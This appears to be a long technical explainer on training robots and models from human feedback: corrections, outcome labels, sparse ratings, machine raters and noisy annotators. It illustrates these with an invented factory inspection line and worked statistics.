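$$\pi(a \mid o, \text{positive}) = \pi(a \mid o)\,\frac{P(\text{positive} \mid o,a)}{P(\text{positive} \mid o)}$$

Suppose 80% of the grips in the log are edge grips, and a quarter of those are labeled positive. The other 20% are center grips, and three quarters of those are labeled positive, so 35% of all grips are positive. When the input includes "Advantage: positive", the probability of a center grip rises from 20% to 0.2 × 0.75/0.35 = 43%. The next round then starts with a larger share of center grips. If the log contained no center grips, the label couldn't produce one, and an operator would have to demonstrate it.

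Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the actions in the robots' own attempts counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robots already succeeded but worked slowly, they lowered the share to 10%.

### What RECAP achieved

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on two-armed robots. They measured success rate and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. The table compares the final models with the same model after training on demonstrations for the task.

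| Task | Time limit | Robot's own attempts | Attempts with corrections | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 | 429 | more than doubled |
| Diverse laundry | 500 s | 450 | 287 | more than doubled |
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds | none | rose by 50% |
| Box assembly | 600 s | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | fell at first, then doubled in the second round |

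The failure rate roughly halved for espresso and diverse laundry. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except diverse laundry, which the researchers measured on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items.

Most of the extra throughput must have come from the robots working faster. Raising the success rate from 80% to 90%, for example, adds only an eighth more completed drinks per attempt. Human corrections are a poor way to teach speed, and Amin and colleagues found that useful corrections became hard to give once the robots folded T-shirts about as fast as the experts. The penalty of 1 per step favors faster work even when nobody can demonstrate it.

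Models trained on the same T-shirt and shorts data with two other update rules fell far short of RECAP's throughput and struggled to improve on the starting model. The two rules were advantage-weighted regression, which imitates high-advantage actions more strongly, and PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update.

It is harder to tell how much the corrections contributed. In a stricter test, the robot folded a shirt with its collar facing up 97% of the time after two rounds. Amin and colleagues attribute this to the robot's own practice, without interventions. But the appendix of their 2025 version lists 658 correction episodes for the same test, so the result is weak evidence that practice alone is enough. The T-shirt and shorts result is better evidence because, according to both versions, its training rounds used no corrections.

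The trained robots made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. Unlike short trials, these runs show endurance, but they had no baseline for comparison. Each training round took about 200 hours of computing on an H100, a data-center chip, so a plant could repeat it every few weeks but probably not every night.

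### Learning While Deploying

RECAP collects a batch of episodes, retrains the model and repeats. *Learning While Deploying*, the May 2026 study by Wang and colleagues at the robot maker AgiBot and elsewhere, instead updates the model while the robots work. Four of the study's 16 robots restocked groceries in four settings. The other 12 made tea, juice and cocktails or packed shoes, tasks that took three to five minutes per attempt.

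The reward of 1 comes only at the end of a successful attempt, so it is hard to assign credit to individual actions when an attempt lasts several minutes. Wang and colleagues give the example of an attempt to make tea that fails late because of a poor grasp near the beginning.

Before deployment, the model was trained on 652.5 hours of stored data, about a third of it from failures. The online stage lasted four hours and added about 60 robot-hours of data. Each training batch drew about equally from the old and new data, so by the end an hour of new data was sampled roughly 11 times as often as an hour of old data. The robots received an updated model every 50 training steps.

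#### Estimating value

RECAP's value function learns from how each episode actually ended. Wang and colleagues use bootstrapping, in which the estimate for one moment depends partly on the estimate for the next. A model called the critic scores each one-second action chunk $a_t$ in a situation $s_t$. Training moves its score, $Q(s_t,a_t)$, toward

$$r_t + \gamma^{30}\,\text{Quantile}_\tau\big(V(s_{t+30})\big)$$

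where $r_t$ is the reward earned during the chunk and $\gamma = 0.9999$ slightly discounts each of its 30 steps. $V$ is a probability distribution, again over 201 bins, of the critic's scores for actions recorded in that situation. The quantile picks a score from this distribution, and a higher $\tau$ picks a higher one.

Bootstrapping can credit the part of a failed attempt that went well. If a robot brews the tea correctly and then drops the cup, the brewing still gets credit because it led to a situation from which other attempts succeeded.

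The distribution helps when the recorded actions led to very different results. Suppose six of ten actions score 0.2 and four score 0.9. The average, 0.48, matches none of them. A $\tau$ of 0.5 gives 0.2, while a $\tau$ of 0.8 gives 0.9, the score the robot could get by choosing well. Wang and colleagues raise $\tau$ when the distribution is narrow and lower it when the distribution is wide, to avoid trusting a lucky result.

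Each update carries credit back by one second, so a reward at the end of a four-minute task needs at least 240 updates to reach the beginning. During the offline stage, the researchers cut this minimum to 24 for the long tasks by looking ten chunks ahead. They went back to one chunk for the online stage, where looking further ahead worked less well. They suggest this may be because a longer stretch is more likely to include both the robot's actions and an operator's.

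#### Updating the policy

The critic also shows which small change to a movement would raise its score. Passing that information back through all the refinement steps of a flow-matching model is expensive and unstable. A method called Q-learning with Adjoint Matching gives each refinement step its own training target instead. Together, these targets move the policy toward

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)$$

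where $\pi_\beta$ is the policy trained on demonstrations and $\lambda$ controls how closely the new policy stays to it. An action becomes more likely if the critic scores it highly, but the policy has little reason to try movements that no demonstration resembles. During deployment, the researchers updated only the part of the model that generates movements, and left its vision and language parts fixed.

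When an operator takes over, the system logs their movements as it logs the robot's, with a reward that depends on how the episode ended and no special credit for the operator. In the worked episode, the critic could learn that the operator's new grip was good and that the hesitation wasted time.

#### Results and human help

| Method | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
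| Demonstrations only | 84% | 68% | 76% |
| HG-DAgger | 96% | 73% | 85% |
| RECAP | 95% | 77% | 85% |
| Learning While Deploying, before the online stage | 97% | 79% | 88% |
| Learning While Deploying, after it | 99% | 91% | 95% |

The 95% average overstates how often the robots finished a long task without a mistake. The grocery figures are success rates, but evaluators scored the long tasks step by step, giving half credit for a small flaw or a single retry. If each step of a seven-step task independently succeeded 91% of the time, the robot would complete all seven in about half its attempts.

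The comparison with RECAP also has limits. Amin and colleagues had trained a separate RECAP model for each task, whereas Wang and colleagues adapted the method to train one model for eight tasks. They gave RECAP two rounds of 60 robot-hours but not the older failures that Learning While Deploying used in its offline stage. A comparison within their own system is more informative. When they replaced the distribution of values with a single number and kept everything else the same, the final score on the long tasks fell from 91% to 78%. Much of the gain on those tasks therefore seems to come from estimating value well.

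People did a great deal of work before the robots began learning on their own. The stored data included 336.6 hours of demonstrations and 187.9 hours in which a person deliberately guided the robot through likely failures, which together make up 80% of the total. People also intervened when necessary during the online stage, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often. The four-hour figure therefore measures how quickly a well-prepared model can improve, and a plant starting from nothing would need far more time.

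### Keeping only the successes

Value functions are hard to train, and a short task may not need one. *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler method called Hi-ORS, which fine-tunes the robot's policy on whole successful episodes, including any corrections. An operator helps the robot succeed often enough to produce examples to imitate.

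In one task, a robot arm had to pick up a thin moisturizer package and insert it into a base. Hi-ORS reached 80% success after an hour and a half of training on the robot. Without human corrections, it reached 0%, because the robot almost never succeeded by itself and so had little to learn from. With a learned reward classifier instead of human success labels, it reached 60%, and the researchers think the classifier mistook some recovery attempts for successes. Each figure comes from only ten trials. Eight successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate from about 49% to 94%, so the difference between 80% and 60% could easily be chance, but the drop to 0% almost certainly isn't.

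Hi-ORS also did better than two methods that rely on value functions, which seems to contradict the results from Learning While Deploying. Task length probably explains much of the difference. Episodes in the Hi-ORS experiments typically lasted about 20 seconds and provided little data for training a critic, whereas Learning While Deploying used tasks that lasted minutes and had hundreds of hours of data.

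Filtering can't separate the good and bad parts of an episode, so the robot would learn to copy all eight seconds of the worked episode, including the edge grip that made the intervention necessary. In a short task, the robot may learn both the mistake and a reliable way to recover from it, which is still an improvement. Lu and colleagues' robot did better when allowed more retries, while a model trained only on demonstrations hardly benefited.

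### From interventions to outcome labels

*Learning from Fleet Experience*, published in October 2026, used interventions to improve the robots' initial policy, then stopped collecting them. Training on demonstrations gave an average success rate of 36.3% over the five tasks. HG-DAgger, with operators correcting many robots in parallel, raised it to 81.0%. In the last stage, people only labeled episodes as successes or failures, reset the workstations and watched for safety problems, and the average rose to 97.3%.

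The last stage, like Hi-ORS, imitates only successful episodes, but it uses the failures to decide which parts to practice:

1. When a robot fails, the software takes up to three seconds of video and joint positions from near the end of the attempt. It leaves out the last third of a second, because the operator may have pressed the failure button late.
2. It searches the whole fleet's successful episodes for moments that look similar.
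3. It selects the ten closest matches and adds about a second before and after each.
4. Training samples these segments more often.

If a robot keeps dropping parts while lifting them, the method trains it more on successful lifts, including some by other robots. In a test of this method, 16 robots packed phones into boxes with a success rate of 86.7%, compared with 64.2% when training sampled all successful episodes equally. Leaving out the extra second before and after each match reduced the rate to 57.5%, which suggests that the actions leading up to a difficult moment matter a great deal.

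Only the phone-packing task used all 96 robots; the other tasks used 16 or 32. Success on phone packing rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The researchers tested each final model 120 times on two robots that had not supplied any training data, which is a stronger test than the one in Lu and colleagues' study.

The method did worse with small fleets. With eight robots, its performance on phone packing and stool assembly fell below the level that interventions had already reached. The researchers suggest that small fleets may not produce enough varied successes to match the failures. On the three harder tasks, training on interventions from a single robot and its operator could also leave the model worse than it was after demonstrations alone. A factory with only a few robots shouldn't expect to drop human corrections as early as this study did.

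The final models also beat RECAP by an average of 11.5 percentage points and RLT, an online learning method, by 12.3, although both of those methods kept using human corrections. But RECAP got only one round of training, and RLT ran on a single robot. The results show that corrections aren't always necessary once a large fleet succeeds most of the time, but they don't show that corrections no longer help.

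### When nobody intervenes

A supervised robot controls itself most of the time. The log looks the same whether the operator leaves the robot alone because its movements are fine, because the operator is watching another robot, or because the operator has seen a problem but hasn't reached the controls yet.

Some methods count an action as approved if the operator doesn't override it. Wang and colleagues' drone study included a version of COACH that gave −1 to each action the operator overrode and +0.1 to each one the operator left alone. An action that the operator overrides once in 20 times receives a total reward of 19 × 0.1 − 1 = +0.9, so training makes it more likely. The operator in that study intervened only when an action was unsafe or clearly inefficient, so many of the approved actions may have been mediocre.

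Inattention makes this worse. Suppose ten of every 100 robot attempts need help, and an operator notices eight of them. Of the 92 attempts left alone, two are bad. The plant then assigns more robots to the same operator, who now notices only four of the ten. Six of the 96 attempts left alone are now bad, so most of the mistakes count as approved. The number of interventions has also halved, which a manager could easily take as a sign that the robot is improving.

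Outcome labels avoid much of this problem. RECAP and Learning While Deploying don't give the robot reward for an operator's silence, so an unnoticed bad grip still counts against the robot if it leads to a failure or, in RECAP, slows the task. Both methods need somebody to check the result at the end, which is usually easier than watching every movement.

When an operator reacts late, the penalty falls on the wrong commands. At 50 commands per second, the robot executes 25 more commands during a half-second reaction. Shifting the feedback back by a fixed interval, as Suhr and Artzi did with button presses, misses any cause that lies further back. In the worked episode, the operator took over at the start of the fourth second. A method that penalized only the second before would penalize the lift, although the trouble began with the grip. A good value function would locate the problem at the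 grip, because its prediction falls as soon as the robot takes hold of the edge.

Successful rescues can mislead the value function too. Suppose a robot that starts to drop a part recovers by itself only 20% of the time, but an operator steps in nine times out of ten and always saves the part. Then 92% of the slips in the log end in success. A value function trained on these outcomes will treat a slip as a minor delay, and the robot may learn to depend on an operator who won't always be there.

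A plant should log when each takeover began and ended, what the robot was about to do, and how many robots the operator was watching. It should also let the robot finish some attempts without help, where a failure would do no harm, to measure how often the robot succeeds by itself.

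## When few answers are judged

Most people who use a deployed model rarely rate its answers. Over nine weeks, 372 Google developers using a text-only coding assistant clicked thumbs up or down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6% (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, *Reading Between the Lines*, 2025). Users of Meta's chatbot gave hearts to about one response in a thousand, and Han and colleagues found these hearts concentrated in a few kinds of conversation, such as companionship, recommendations and personal writing. People who click the thumbs on Anthropic's Claude chatbot are a self-selected group, who may mostly rate very good and very bad answers (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026).

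Users' replies contain more feedback than their clicks. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of each developer's next message and found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns. The classifier's label was right 75% of the time in a hand-checked sample, so the extra feedback comes with many more errors.

Marking flags is part of the operator's job on the invented inspection line, so a much larger share of answers gets judged there than at Google. If the operators marked flags only as often as Google's developers clicked thumbs, they would mark three of the day's 500 flags.

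### What a few marks do to an update

An update based on few marks is noisy. The random error in an average reward is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the individual rewards and $n$ is the number of marks, so halving the error takes four times as many marks. With rewards of +1 and −1, the line's 160 right and 340 wrong flags average −0.36, which pushes the model to flag less often. If only three randomly chosen flags are marked, there is a 24% chance that at least two are right, and the update then pushes the model to flag more often. With 500 marks, this practically never happens.

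Developers can take smaller training steps or wait for a larger batch, but both slow the model's progress. At three marks a day, the plant would need 167 days to collect as many as it now collects in one day. Training repeatedly on the few marks available isn't a full solution, because a large network can memorize a few dozen photographs, including irrelevant details such as dust on the lens.

A few vocal users can also dominate a small log. Suppose 20 inspectors give 100 marks on faint scratches. Two give 32 marks each and call every scratch acceptable, while the other 18 give two each and call every scratch a defect. By total marks, "acceptable" wins 64 to 36. Giving each inspector equal weight reverses the result to 18 to 2 for "defect", but makes the average as noisy as one based on 44 equally weighted marks.

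Even a large log can contain very few examples of one kind of judgement. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate simulated robots' behavior. Early in training, nearly all the ratings were "bad", and the reward model learned to predict "bad" for everything. The researchers included every available kind of rating in each training batch and gave the rare ones more weight. They also switched to a loss less affected by mislabeled examples, and this change helped most.

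### Choosing what to ask

A plant can get more information from each mark by choosing which answers to show the operator, for example those the model is unsure of. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the operator's mark supplies one bit of information when the model gives "defect" a probability of 0.50, but only 0.14 bits on average when it gives 0.98.

A model can be unsure because it lacks training or because the photograph is blurred, and human feedback helps much less when the photograph is blurred. Comparing the predictions of several models helps distinguish these causes. If 100 models all put the chance of a defect at 50%, their agreement suggests that the photograph is ambiguous. If half put it at 10% and half at 90%, a person's judgment would show which half was closer.

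Asghari and colleagues used this idea in their text-only experiment with simulated feedback. They attached 100 small scoring networks to one reward model, which increased its size by less than 5%. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, and the software chose the pair on which the networks' predicted preferences varied most. When the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, this method chose "positive" and "Neutral". The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and a person's choice between those would teach the model almost nothing. The method takes more computing time because the policy writes 16 answers instead of two and the software compares 120 possible pairs.

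Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, choose questions that reduce uncertainty about the reward differences most relevant to improving the policy. There is little point in asking an inspector to compare two descriptions the model would almost never write.

Scoring networks that share the same underlying model can still agree on a wrong answer, especially for a part that none of them has seen. Asking the operator about novel images can catch these cases. Software converts each photograph into a vector and selects those furthest from the vectors of parts already judged. This selects photographs of new products, but also ones with unusual glare or taken through a dirty lens, so the plant should limit how many it sends to the operator.

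All three methods tend to select difficult cases, which take longer to judge and are easier to misjudge. The selected cases also aren't typical of the cases the model handles, so measuring its overall accuracy still requires a random sample.

### Using a vision-language model as the rater

A reward model or a vision-language model can rate the answers that nobody judges, while people handle the doubtful cases. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, tested this division of labor on simulated robot tasks. Their "oracle" is a trusted source of judgements, which can be a person or a large vision-language model. The method, called ROVED, repeats these steps:

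1. A small vision-language model measures how closely each camera frame matches a written description of the task. It adds up the scores for two clips of 50 steps and labels the higher-scoring clip as better.
2. Software compares this label with the prediction of the reward model being trained. If they agree closely enough, it keeps the label.
3. If the reward model gives the label a probability below 1 in 1,000, the software reverses the label.
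4. The cases in between are doubtful, and the software sends up to 32 from each batch of 128 pairs to the oracle.
5. The oracle's answers train the reward model and a few small layers added to the vision-language model, whose original weights stay fixed.

On most of eight tasks, the robots needed half as many oracle judgements to perform as well as robots trained by an earlier method, PEBBLE. On the drawer-opening task, they needed 80% fewer. Sending randomly chosen pairs to the oracle worked less well than sending doubtful ones. When Ghosh and colleagues stopped updating the small vision-language model with the oracle's answers, success rose at first and then fell.

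A rater adapted to one task also helped with the next. In the best case, the robots needed 2,500 judgements instead of 25,000. The inspection line would still take five days to collect that many marks.

The rater's size also affects speed. The large vision-language model that Ghosh and colleagues tried as an oracle took about five seconds per judgement, compared with less than 0.009 seconds for the small one. At five seconds each, rating the line's 10,000 daily images one after another would take about 14 hours.

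*RoboReward* replaced human rewards completely in a test on a real robot arm. The researchers trained a vision-language model with 8 billion weights to watch a robot's attempt and score its progress from 1 to 5. Most robot datasets contain few failures, so they created some by pairing videos of successful attempts with instructions the robot hadn't carried out, or cutting the videos short. They then used three sources of reward to train the same robot policy on two tasks. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

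| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With 20 trials each, the difference between 50% and 75% could be due to chance, but the rise from 5% to 50% almost certainly isn't. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, did much worse than the RoboReward model as a source of reward. It was also less accurate on the researchers' benchmark of 2,831 human-checked attempts, where its scores were off by an average of 0.91 points, compared with 0.67 for the RoboReward model.

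The same rater did poorly on other tasks. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) used it to train a robot arm to close a drawer, pick up an apple and stack a cube. The rater often failed to tell near successes from real ones, the arm's success rate didn't improve reliably, and people had to keep intervening. The study's own rater, which learned from three successful videos of each task, could replace the success signal that people normally give by keyboard. A general rater therefore seems to need some examples from the setting where it will be used.

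### ARHI: a rater that learns from interventions

*Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation for Real-Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhou, Ao and colleagues, 2026) presents ARHI (adaptive reward via human interaction), a method that updates a pretrained visual reward model while the robot is learning. ARHI keeps the model's main network fixed to preserve its general knowledge, and uses occasional human interventions to make small updates to the reward.

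*Self-adaptive rewarded man-in-loop robot true machine reinforcement learning method* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a patent application by largely the same team, describes how such a system can work. The reward model consists of a fixed vision-language model and a small trainable part that estimates progress. It first trains on videos from the internet or open robot datasets, with each frame labeled by how far through the video it is, and then on demonstrations of the robot's own task.

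During practice, the operator can correct two things:

- **The robot's movement.** If the robot is unsafe or off course, the operator takes over, and the policy learns from the operator's movements.
- **The reward model's verdict.** If the reward model declares success too early, the operator sends a "continue" signal. If it misses a success, the operator sends "stop".

Software then turns these few signals into labels for many frames. In a successful attempt without help, the progress label rises evenly from start to finish, so the frame two seconds into an eight-second attempt gets 0.25. If the operator took over, the software lowers the labels for a short period before the takeover by a penalty that decays over that period. If that period were two seconds, one takeover would relabel 20 frames at ten frames per second. The updated reward model then supplies a reward throughout the attempt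 instead of only at the end.

These 20 labels contain much less information than 20 separate judgements. A short period can also miss the movement that caused the trouble.

Zhou and colleagues tested ARHI on six manipulation tasks with real robots, where it outperformed what they describe as strong baselines. It reduced human effort by 28.0% and made the drop in performance under changed conditions 47.6% smaller. For example, if a baseline's success rate fell from 90% to 60% under new conditions, ARHI's would fall from 90% to about 74%. These are relative figures, so a plant can't use them to predict how many hours of help its own robots would need.

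The patent contrasts the approach with HIL-SERL, in which operators correct a robot's movements but the reward model stays fixed. A robot trained that way can keep receiving a reward for a false success, however often someone corrects its movements. *EvoHIL* (2026) addresses the same weakness by using operators' confirmations of success to update the reward model. Those confirmations don't train the policy, whereas ARHI uses takeovers to train both the reward model and the policy. EvoHIL also trains the robot on recordings with altered lighting, which prepares it for some visual changes without more human work.

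### Reusing old judgements

A plant can also use each judgement in more than one update. *CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service"; Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a text-only model with 8 billion weights. The model had to follow complex rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. An automatic checker supplied the rewards, so the experiment tests learning from limited experience but not from human judgement.

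The model was trained on 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, with one conversation per scenario. The system stored each conversation with its reward and trained on random batches of these conversations. To correct for changes in the model since a conversation was stored, it used the ratio of current to logged probability, kept within limits. It discarded each conversation after a set number of updates.

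The table shows how often the model followed the rules, averaged over nine runs. The first column of results covers groups of scenarios that the model hadn't yet trained on, and the second covers all 100 after training.

| Method | Later scenarios, before training on them | All scenarios at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 27.2% |
| Earlier examples in the prompt | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 43.9% |
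| PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 75.2% |

The last three methods change the model's weights. The 61.2% is the better measure of how well SDPO's training carries over to new cases, because the 75.2% comes from scenarios the model had practiced on. SDPO also learns from text feedback, whereas the other two learn from a single number. Some of its lead may therefore come from richer feedback, which an inspector's single mark wouldn't provide.

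Fallah and colleagues let REINFORCE++ reuse conversations for up to 1, 5, 25 or 50 updates. Results improved up to 25. At 50, the stored conversations differed too much from what the current model would produce, and training became unstable, though training with SDPO remained stable at that limit.

That limit comes from training on the model's own old answers. It matters less for the inspection line's flags, because the plant turns each mark into a correct label for a photograph. The label stays useful as long as the plant makes the part and keeps the same definition of a defect.

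Recorded behavior can be reused with new rewards. Luu and colleagues recalculated the rewards for all their stored experience after each update to their reward model. A plant can do the same with old descriptions, although the new rewards will contain the reward model's mistakes.

### When the rater shares the model's mistakes

The main objection to machine raters is that they can share the errors of the model they are training. Suppose the inspection model mistakes a reflection for a scratch, and the plant builds its rater from the same vision-language model. The rater may make the same mistake and reward the model for flagging a scratch, which would make the error more common. Sending people only the cases the rater is unsure about won't catch this if the rater is confident. *DAPPER* (2025), a study of robot training, warns that vision-language models are often overconfident when they stand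 in for human judges.

Using a different company's model reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models used as judges favor models that make mistakes similar to their own.

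These studies used text, but the same problem could affect image raters. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself because it accepts wrong answers that it would also give. It underrates more accurate models because it marks some of their correct answers wrong. A rater that was good enough at first could therefore start penalizing correct flags once the inspection model becomes more accurate than the rater.

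Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of model and judge against known correct answers. A plant can do this by having an inspector check a random sample of the rater's decisions, including the confident ones. Suppose the rater approves 250 of the day's 500 flags, which gives an average reward of 0. The inspector checks 100 of those 500 flags at random, 50 of which the rater had approved. The inspector rejects 20 of those 50 and approves 2 of the 50 that the rater had rejected. The inspector's average reward is −0.36, so the plant should lower its estimate for all 500 flags to match.

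The check also shows whether the rater is worth using. With 22 disagreements in 100, the corrected average has a random error of about 0.087, barely lower than the 0.093 from the inspector's 100 marks alone. With only four disagreements, two in each direction, the error would fall to 0.04.

Correcting the average doesn't correct individual rewards. To correct those, the plant needs to look at the disagreements. If most of them involve reflections, the plant can retrain the rater on those photographs and stop using its rewards for similar photographs until the rater passes another check.

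### One hour on the inspection line

Suppose the plant can spend one hour of inspectors' time a day on feedback. Marking all 500 flags takes 33 minutes, which leaves almost 27. Filling in the feedback form described earlier would take 24 of those minutes and collect more detail about the flags. Alternatively, an inspector could use the remaining time to check 266 parts, at six seconds each, that the model passed but a second model rates as suspicious.

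| | More detail about flags | Suspicious passed parts |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on flags | 500 | 500 |
| Extra feedback | 65 reasons, 15 corrected outlines, 10 comments and 25 second opinions | 266 marks on passed parts |
| Missed defects found | 0 | 20, if the selection contains half of them |
| Total time | 57 minutes | 60 minutes |

The first plan improves the model's outlines and shows why the model raises false alarms. It also resolves the 25 flags that the first inspector couldn't judge, which the second plan leaves without a reward. But under the first plan the model learns nothing about the 40 defects it missed.

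The second plan gives the model examples of defects that it currently passes. It is optimistic to assume that the second model would find half of them, since it may miss many of the same cracks. But 266 passed parts chosen at random would contain only about one defect, so a second model that found just five would still be useful. The other marks are also useful because they show the model which suspicious-looking parts are sound.

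A plant that considers missed defects worse than false alarms should usually choose the second plan. It could return to the first for a day or two when a new product arrives or the false alarms change, since the causes of false alarms are likely to repeat from day to day.

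## When operators make mistakes or disagree

In most of the examples so far, the inspector has marked nearly every flag correctly. Real operators press the wrong button, follow different rules about what counts as a defect, and sometimes want different things from the model. In all three cases, the log contains similar answers with opposite marks, but each problem needs a different remedy.

### Slips, unclear standards and real disagreement

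A slip is a mark that the inspector would take back after a second look. If slips are equally likely on every part, the plant can compensate by collecting more marks and correcting the rewards.

Inspectors can disagree because the instructions are unclear. If the form allows scratches "within tolerance" but gives no length, one inspector may accept 2 mm and another 3 mm. More marks from both won't settle whether the model should treat a 2.5 mm scratch as a defect. The plant has to set a limit, add example photographs and re-mark the affected parts.

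Operators still disagree after reading the same clear instructions, even when none of them is mistaken. An inspector may want a short description of a scratch to decide quickly, while the technician who repairs the part wants its length and depth.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions for people who rate text-only chatbots. They add the case of a person who has no opinion but answers anyway, and recommend dropping such answers or giving them less weight. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on what was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Verdicts can therefore depend on whose ratings are counted, though this doesn't prove that the filtered verdicts are better.

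Estimates of "noise" in preference data often mix mistakes with ambiguity and disagreement. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noisy share at 1.4% in one public dataset, 39% in another and 48% in a third. Random labeling would produce 50%, so much of that 48% is probably ambiguity or disagreement.

### Measuring the mistakes

A known-answer case is a part whose condition the plant has established another way, such as under a microscope. Suppose the plant mixes 100 known false alarms and 100 known defects into the ordinary flags. The inspector marks 20 of the false alarms as right, so the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers that operators mark as right) is 0.2. The inspector also marks 10 of the real defects as wrong, so the false rejection rate (the share of right answers that operators mark as wrong) is 0.1. At 4 seconds each,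 the 200 cases take 13 minutes, which the plant can spread over ten shifts. The two estimates have random errors of about 0.04 and 0.03.

The test cases have to be as difficult as ordinary flags. A plant that used only deep cracks and spotless parts would underestimate both error rates. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) measured the error rates of automatic reward models by changing numbers in correct mathematics solutions, but such artificial errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Operators should also see the test cases on their usual screen and at different times in the shift, because seeing the model's answer first can change their marks, as can fatigue.

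Showing an inspector the same part again a few days later tests consistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of text answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in only 59% of those where their original preference was slight. If everyone had a settled preference and made random errors, 68% agreement would imply an error rate of 20%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but some people may not have had a settled preference. Repeating a comparison also won't reveal mistakes that a person makes every time.

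A second inspector can catch some of those mistakes. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) notes that disagreement can indicate a mistake where only one label can be correct. To find disagreements, though, the plant has to pay for at least two marks per part. To separate mistakes from reasonable differences, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, asked annotators in a text task to explain each label and then judge whether the explanations were valid. On the inspection line, one inspector might explain a mark as "2.5 mm, over the limit" and another as "2.5 mm, under the limit", and both explanations would be valid if nobody had written down the limit.

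| | Same inspector sees the part again | Two inspectors see the part | After the plant clarifies the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | Marks sometimes differ | Marks sometimes differ | Little changes |
| Unclear standard | Marks usually match | Marks differ on borderline parts | Most differences disappear |
| Real disagreement | Marks usually match | Marks differ | Differences remain |

### Combining several inspectors' marks

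A majority vote treats all inspectors as equally reliable, as Pref-GUIDE's voting did with people's reward models. The Dawid-Skene method, which dates from 1979, estimates the correct answers and each person's error rates together:

1. Take the majority mark on each flag as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each inspector's marks with that guess to estimate their false acceptance and false rejection rates.
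3. Use those rates to compute the probability that each flag is right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Suppose one careful inspector has an error rate of 5% and two careless ones each have an error rate of 30%. The careful inspector marks a flag as right, and the other two mark it as wrong. If the flag is right, the chance of these marks is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.086. If it's wrong, the chance is 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.025. Since 32% of the line's flags are right, Bayes' rule gives this flag a 62% chance of being right, although the majority marked it as wrong. The plant can use 0.62 as the reward.

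The method assumes that inspectors make mistakes independently. If the two careless inspectors learned the same wrong rule, the method may treat their agreement as evidence that they are right and rate the careful inspector as unreliable. Automatic judges also share mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic rewards, reports that nine leading AI judges together gave only about as much information as two independent votes. Including some cases with known answers helps keep the reliability estimates accurate.

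The plant needs three marks on only a sample of its flags. Collecting two extra marks on 50 flags a day would take under seven minutes, and the plant could use the resulting error rates to correct the single marks on the other 450.

### The corrected reward

Suppose one inspector with a false acceptance rate of 0.2 and a false rejection rate of 0.1 marks all of the day's flags.

| | Marked right | Marked wrong | Total |
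|---|---|---|---|
| Real defects | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| False alarms | 68 | 272 | 340 |
| Total | 212 | 288 | 500 |

The log contains 212 flags marked right, although only 160 are. To correct this, let $m$ be the mark and $r$ the true reward, both 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and let $f_a$ and $f_r$ be the false acceptance and false rejection rates. A wrong flag gets an average mark of $f_a$ and a right one gets $1-f_r$, so

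$$E[m \mid r] = f_a + (1-f_a-f_r)\,r.$$

Solving for $r$ and using the actual mark in place of its average gives the corrected reward:

$$\hat r = \frac{m-f_a}{1-f_a-f_r}$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) adapted this idea from earlier work on mislabeled training data. On the inspection line, a flag marked right gets a reward of 0.8/0.7 = 1.143, and a flag marked wrong gets −0.2/0.7 = −0.286. The average reward over the 500 flags is (212 × 1.143 − 288 × 0.286)/500 = 0.32, which is the true share of correct flags.

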